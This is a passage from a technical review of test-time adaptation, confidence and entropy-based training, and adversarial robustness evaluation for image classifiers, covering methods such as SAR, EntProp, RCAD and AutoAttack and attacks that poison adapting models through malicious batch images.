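EATA's filters, which select confident and varied predictions, fail completely on the longer stream without the penalty on changing the weights, although they look like the best part of the method on the shorter one. RDumb keeps the filters but replaces the penalty with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 updates. Press and colleagues intended it as a simple baseline, and it beat every method they tested. On a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. Resetting discards useful adaptation along with the errors, and the best interval may vary between deployments.

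SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), resets the model only when the running average of the entropy falls below a threshold, treating extreme confidence as a symptom of collapse. It also skips high-entropy images, because they tend to produce large, noisy gradients. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a later version of this work, notes that some low-entropy images have large gradients too. SAR also optimizes for weights that tolerate small changes, which limits the damage from one bad update.

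SAR now trails the newer methods and can fail badly. In Nielen and colleagues' tests, it was 13 points behind DSBR on ImageNet-C with the ResNet-50. In Kang and Guo's tests, it cut the accuracy of a ConvNeXt version of CLIP on CIFAR-10-C from 64.2% to 11.9%. They used each method's published settings for every model, so better tuning might have avoided some of that loss. Neither study includes EATA or RDumb in its main comparison, and the main tests use much shorter streams than CCC. It is therefore unclear whether DSBR and CAMA would beat a simple reset in long use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) updates the 2022 version of EATA with a term that can raise or lower entropy, depending on the image, to correct the network's confidence.

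Another common safeguard is to take the training signal for the adapting network, the student, from a teacher, a slower-changing copy whose weights are a running average of the student's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this only delays the problem. With the usual setting, the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each update, so after 5,000 updates the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher. By then the student's errors have been averaged into the teacher and return to the student through the training signal.

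They compared this moving teacher with a frozen one, whose weights never change. With a loss that compares features of different views of an image, the student's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-C was 35.5% with the moving teacher and 35.4% with the frozen one. When they repeated the same sequence 20 times, accuracy fell to 22.1% with the moving teacher and rose to 36.9% with the frozen one. On CCC, accuracy was 5.8% with the moving teacher, 31.8% with the frozen one, and 16.8% without adaptation. A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't grow as the student changes.

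### Training on uncertain images instead

Some researchers argue that a network learns more from uncertain examples, and the methods based on this idea use true labels. *EntProp* (Enomoto, 2024) builds on AdvProp's separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. Enomoto noticed that some clean images have entropies as high as those of adversarial images, and treats these clean images as the ones most worth altering.

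In each update, EntProp blends pairs of images and their labels using the standard MixUp technique, then trains on the whole batch through the main layers. It then picks the images with the highest entropy, perturbs them to raise their loss, and trains on them through the second set of layers. The first attack step adds almost no computation because it reuses gradients from the first pass.

The table gives a ResNet-50's clean accuracy and its average accuracy on corrupted images. For birds and pets, Enomoto fine-tuned a network that was already trained on ImageNet. MixProp uses MixUp images in place of AdvProp's adversarial ones, and EntProp here selects 60% of each batch:

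| Training | Relative cost | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Pets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 79.3% / 51.0% | 82.0% / 48.4% | 92.2% / 50.0% | 76.1% / 39.6% |
| MixProp | 2 | 81.8% / 55.6% | 83.8% / 56.8% | 93.0% / 59.8% | 77.2% / 41.8% |
| AdvProp | 7 | 78.1% / 58.9% | 81.5% / 53.4% | 92.1% / 55.8% | 77.1% / – |
| EntProp | 4 | 80.6% / 60.5% | 82.7% / 64.0% | 92.2% / 66.8% | 76.5% / 44.5% |

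The gains on corrupted images are largest on the two small datasets, where Enomoto thinks making every image adversarial leads to overfitting. On a fifth dataset, of car models, AdvProp beat this version of EntProp.

High-entropy selection accounts for only part of the method's gain. In a test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the harmonic mean of clean and corrupted accuracy was 61.0% for ordinary training, 62.2% with high-entropy selection alone, and 65.2% when MixUp and the attack were added. Selecting images by entropy worked better than selecting them at random when 20% to 70% of the images were selected, but made little difference outside that range. Enomoto says the method isn't effective against adversarial attacks.

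Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, use uncertainty as a target instead of a way to choose images. Their method, RCAD, moves each training image in the direction that raises its loss, about ten times as far as an ordinary adversarial step, until it no longer looks like the original. The network then learns to be unsure about the result:

L(f(x), y) − λ · H( f(x + α ∇ₓL) )

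The first term is the usual loss on the original image with its true label. The second rewards high entropy in the network's prediction on a copy distorted by a large step away from the original. Setlur and colleagues reason that such a step exaggerates patterns that predict the label in the training set only by chance, so a network that stays confident on the distorted image must be relying on them, and raising the entropy reduces that reliance.

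Adding RCAD to four standard training methods on six datasets improved clean test accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations, usually by one to three points. With only 2,000 CIFAR-100 training images, adding it to label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, raised accuracy by about three points. RCAD also had higher clean accuracy than one-step adversarial training and Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, though both of those methods aim mainly at robustness. Training with RCAD took up to 30% longer.

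RCAD needs a large step to work. With small steps on the 2,000-image set, it didn't help, probably because the altered image still shows the object and the network should be confident about it. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the effect of step size with a linear classifier that has one real feature, eight noise features and 20 training examples. Ordinary training reached about 70% test accuracy, and RCAD with a large step reached 100%. With a very small step, the classifier relied on the noise even more than it did with ordinary training.

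### Reliable labels or large gradients

A confident prediction usually has the right label, but training on it barely changes the network. Training on an uncertain prediction changes the network more, but more often in the wrong direction. For a calibrated classifier with two classes, a prediction with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, and using it as a pseudo-label pulls the top score up with a strength of 1 − p. Subtracting the wrong pulls from the right ones leaves an average of (1 − p)(2p − 1). With true labels, every pull is in the right direction, and the average strength is 2p(1 − p).

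| Confidence | Wrong pseudo-labels | Net pull, pseudo-labels | Average pull, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

By this measure, the best pseudo-labels are moderately confident, with the peak at a confidence of 0.75. This fits Niu and colleagues' finding that an entropy threshold of 40% to 50% of the maximum works best, and Rusak and colleagues' finding that a confidence threshold of 0.9 made robust pseudo-labelling worse. Distribution shift usually makes networks overconfident, which weakens the signal. If accuracy is 15 percentage points below confidence at every confidence level, the peak moves to about 0.83 and is half as high.

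The calculation treats each image separately. *The Entropy Enigma* shows that this is incomplete, because adaptation still worked after every correct prediction was removed. A plausible explanation is that mistakes scattered over many classes pull the shared weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correction for a corruption that the images share adds up. Mistakes that favour the same class, such as thousands of foggy photographs labelled "geyser", also add up. A confidence threshold can't detect this because it applies to one image at a time.

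True labels remove both dangers, so the larger gradients of uncertain images become an advantage. In the two-class calculation, a true label at confidence 0.55 produces a gradient about twelve times as large, on average, as one at 0.98. EntProp benefits from this, and so does adversarial training, which lowers the probability of a class known to be right. Lee and Chung's distillation method also gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain. A developer who can afford to label a few hundred images from a new setting should therefore include many on which the classifier is uncertain. The labels must be right, because a mislabelled photograph also produces a large gradient.

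## Whether the gains survive attacks aimed at the defence

Confidence can also mislead the people who test a defence. A reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack may lower it and only a proof can rule one out.

A real attacker can study a defence before attacking it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust mainly because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each of these defences, stayed within the bounds its developers had chosen, and broke six completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

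### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it makes PGD and similar attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation bound. It may include a step that has no gradient, add random noise, or run such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing.

High confidence can have the same effect. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, and someone multiplies all its scores by 100. The ranking stays the same, so the network makes the same predictions. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁵⁵, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds it to zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

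In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy that still scored 79.7% under a strong attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.2% under a more varied set of attacks. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make projected gradient descent (PGD) far more effective.

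Entropy minimisation and training on pseudo-labels both reward larger scores. A network fine-tuned on its own confident predictions could therefore look more robust to PGD without becoming any harder to fool.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use gradients work better than attacks that do.
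- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still leaves some accuracy.
- A larger bound doesn't make the attack more successful.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still not be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise and warn, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, that the list misses some cases of masking.

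### What AutoAttack tests

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack because researchers often tuned their attacks badly and then overestimated their defences. It has no settings to tune, and it runs four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls.
- APGD on a second loss, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
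- The Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

The second loss avoids the scaling problem. In its simplest form, it divides the true class's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the result is 1.26/1.95, or about 0.65, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

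AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. On 49 networks from published defences, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. One network scored 89.5% under the first attack and 0% under the second. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, the TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%, and Uesato and colleagues' network, trained partly on pseudo-labels, from 56.3% to 56.0%.

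Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists the best known estimate of each network's robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score.

### Penalising confidence

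*Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of lowering a network's confidence, which might remove weaknesses that high confidence can hide. Entropy maximisation subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the usual loss, which rewards less confident predictions. Label smoothing replaces the label with a softer target, which in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 0.334 for the true class and 0.074 for each of the other nine.

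The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The last column shows its accuracy on perturbations made using a different network.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | 10 steps, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Entropy maximisation | 94.7% | 37.5% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Label smoothing | 95.2% | 46.1% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
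| Adversarial | 86.5% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial with entropy maximisation | 87.9% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 51.4% | 46.7% | 64.8% |

Label smoothing doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and under the ten-step attack it looks almost as robust as adversarial training. A forty-step attack removes nearly all of that robustness. The ten-step attack was weak partly because each step was a tenth of the bound, so a pixel could move from its original value to the bound only if all ten steps went in the same direction.

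The last column suggests gradient masking. Against the two confidence penalties, perturbations borrowed from another network worked much better than those computed from the network's own gradients, which should be the stronger attack. Among images on which gradient attacks had failed, random search found adversarial examples for 15% with label smoothing, 6% with entropy maximisation and none with adversarial training.

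Jin and colleagues conclude that penalising confidence alone gives robustness only to small perturbations, but that it improves adversarial training. The improvement was largest for perturbations beyond the training bound. At 16/255, the penalty raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under 40-step PGD from 10.3% to 19.6%. At 8/255, under an attack adapted to the penalty, accuracy was 45.1% for the combined method and 45.2% for TRADES, so the combined method's advantage over TRADES at that bound was in clean accuracy.

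Their explanation is that entropy maximisation makes the gradient at the image more than ten times smaller, but also makes the network's output bend sharply nearby. A small gradient at the image is then a poor guide to the output at the edge of the bound. Adversarial training keeps the output closer to a straight line, so in that case a smaller gradient does make the network harder to fool.

### The anti-adversary layer

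*Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) instead makes the network more confident when it makes a prediction. It adds an anti-adversary layer that needs no training. The layer finds the network's predicted class for an image, moves the image two steps to lower the loss on that class, and passes the result to the same network.

Adding the layer to several adversarially trained networks raised their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by an average of 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100. The best CIFAR-10 network went from 60.5% to 79.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

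A robustness gain that large is implausible for a layer that only reinforces the network's existing prediction. If an attacker has made the network classify a cat as a dog, the layer increases the network's confidence in "dog". Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the original network also fools the protected one. That makes the original network's robust accuracy an upper bound on the protected network's, though they describe it as a lower bound.

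*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. Perturbations made on the original network reduced the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%. The layer had pushed confidence close to 1 almost everywhere, which spoiled the gradients for PGD and the scores for the Square Attack. The layer also made each prediction eight times slower.

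Lowering confidence at prediction time was no better. HD, another defence in the same study, adjusts each image to make the network less sure, on the theory that wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. Its developers reported 65.7% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues measured 61.0%, compared with 63.0% for the same network without HD. They tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network at prediction time. The reported robustness was too high for all nine, four made an already robust network less robust, and the slowest took 518 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

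### Malicious images in the same batch

Test-time adaptation adds a risk that a fixed network doesn't have. Because the network learns from each batch, an attacker who submits some of the images can change its predictions on other people's images.

The weak point is the normalisation statistics that Tent and similar methods recompute from each batch. Suppose a channel normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 10 images in a batch of 200 have a value of 10. The mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4. An ordinary image with a value of 1 is now standardised to 0.2 instead of 1, although the image itself is unchanged.

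Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the damage on batches of 200 images with medium corruption. In the first test, the attacker wanted one unaltered image to receive a particular wrong label:

| Adaptation | ImageNet-C, 10 malicious images | CIFAR-10-C, 10 | CIFAR-10-C, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | 99.5% | 25.9% | 92.8% |
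| Tent | 98.7% | 23.2% | 83.9% |
| Pseudo-labels | 96.5% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 96.0% | 24.8% | 86.9% |

In a second test, the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible. With 20 malicious images in each ImageNet-C batch, Tent's error on the other images in the batch rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 60.8% error across all severities of ImageNet-C, so in this setting an attacker can more than cancel the benefit of adapting.

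These attackers knew the network's weights and could see the other images in the batch. In the main tests, they could submit any valid image. When their changes to each image were limited to 8/255, they needed 32 malicious images instead of 16 for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

Starting from an adversarially trained network cut the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with 8 malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Recomputing the statistics also considerably improved these networks' accuracy on corrupted images, which supports the view that adaptation and adversarial training complement each other. Wu and colleagues also blended the batch's statistics with those from training, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.6. This lowered the attack's success rate to about 20% with 20 malicious images and an adversarially trained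 network, without reducing accuracy on corrupted images.

*MedBN* (2024) uses the median instead of the mean. If the ordinary values in the example above follow a bell curve, the ten extreme values would move the median only to about 0.07. *MedBN* tests this defence mainly against attackers who know about it.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes SAFER, which makes several blurred or otherwise altered copies of each image. It discards the version whose internal features agree least with the rest and adapts the network using a weighted average of the predictions for the remaining versions. SAFER made several adaptation methods more accurate on streams containing PGD examples. However, the attacker had prepared those examples in advance on another network, so the main results don't show how SAFER would fare against an attack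 designed to defeat it.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends attacks to federated systems, in which each user's copy of a model adapts to that user's data. Attacks have also become harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only images carrying a chosen mark, such as a small patch. About 90% of the marked images received the attacker's label, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. The attacker knew the original weights but not the adaptation method or the other users' images, and existing defences did little to stop the attack. Monitoring for a class that suddenly becomes too common can reveal an ordinary collapse but would probably miss this attack.

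### Using confidence to reject images

A system can refer an image to a person when the network's confidence is low, instead of trying to classify every image correctly. This works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a confidence threshold would have kept the errors and rejected correct predictions. The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall, and their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

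Grabinski and colleagues also report average calibration errors on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure can't be the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are both highly confident and about 95% accurate. Their formula allows versions that give large gaps more weight, which may explain the figure. They say that adversarial training doesn't always improve calibration on clean images but consistently reduces overconfidence.

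The advantage in rejecting images was mostly limited to PGD. Confidence identified mistakes about equally well in both groups on clean images, common corruptions and images altered by the Square Attack. Adversarial training therefore makes a rejection threshold more useful against the kind of attack used in training, but perhaps not against others.

An attacker who knows about the threshold could lower the network's confidence in images it had classified correctly, sending many of them to the human reviewers. Such attacks still work on adversarially trained networks. Developers should also set a new threshold after adversarial training, because the old one would reject too many images. The same applies to a threshold for choosing pseudo-labels.

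### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of confident predictions with adversarial examples should start from the same trained network and control five things:

- Both methods need the same images and the same access to labels. If self-training uses extra unlabelled images, adversarial fine-tuning should use them too, with the same pseudo-labels. If one method adapts to the test images, so should the other.
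- The compute should be equal, including the passes needed to make altered images, so a method with cheaper updates should be allowed more of them or more tuning.
- The researchers should compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy, because most methods have a setting that trades one for the other. The best way is to vary that setting and plot both accuracies for each method.
- The perturbation bound should be the same in training and in the attack test. For corruptions and natural shifts, the researchers should tune each method's bound on separate images.
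- The researchers should make new attacks for each final network. Old perturbations can badly underestimate the risk, as they did for Democratic Training. AutoAttack is a reasonable start for a network that no longer changes, alongside perturbations borrowed from other networks and an attack designed for the particular defence. If the network will keep adapting in use, the test should include the adaptation and let the attacker submit part of each batch.
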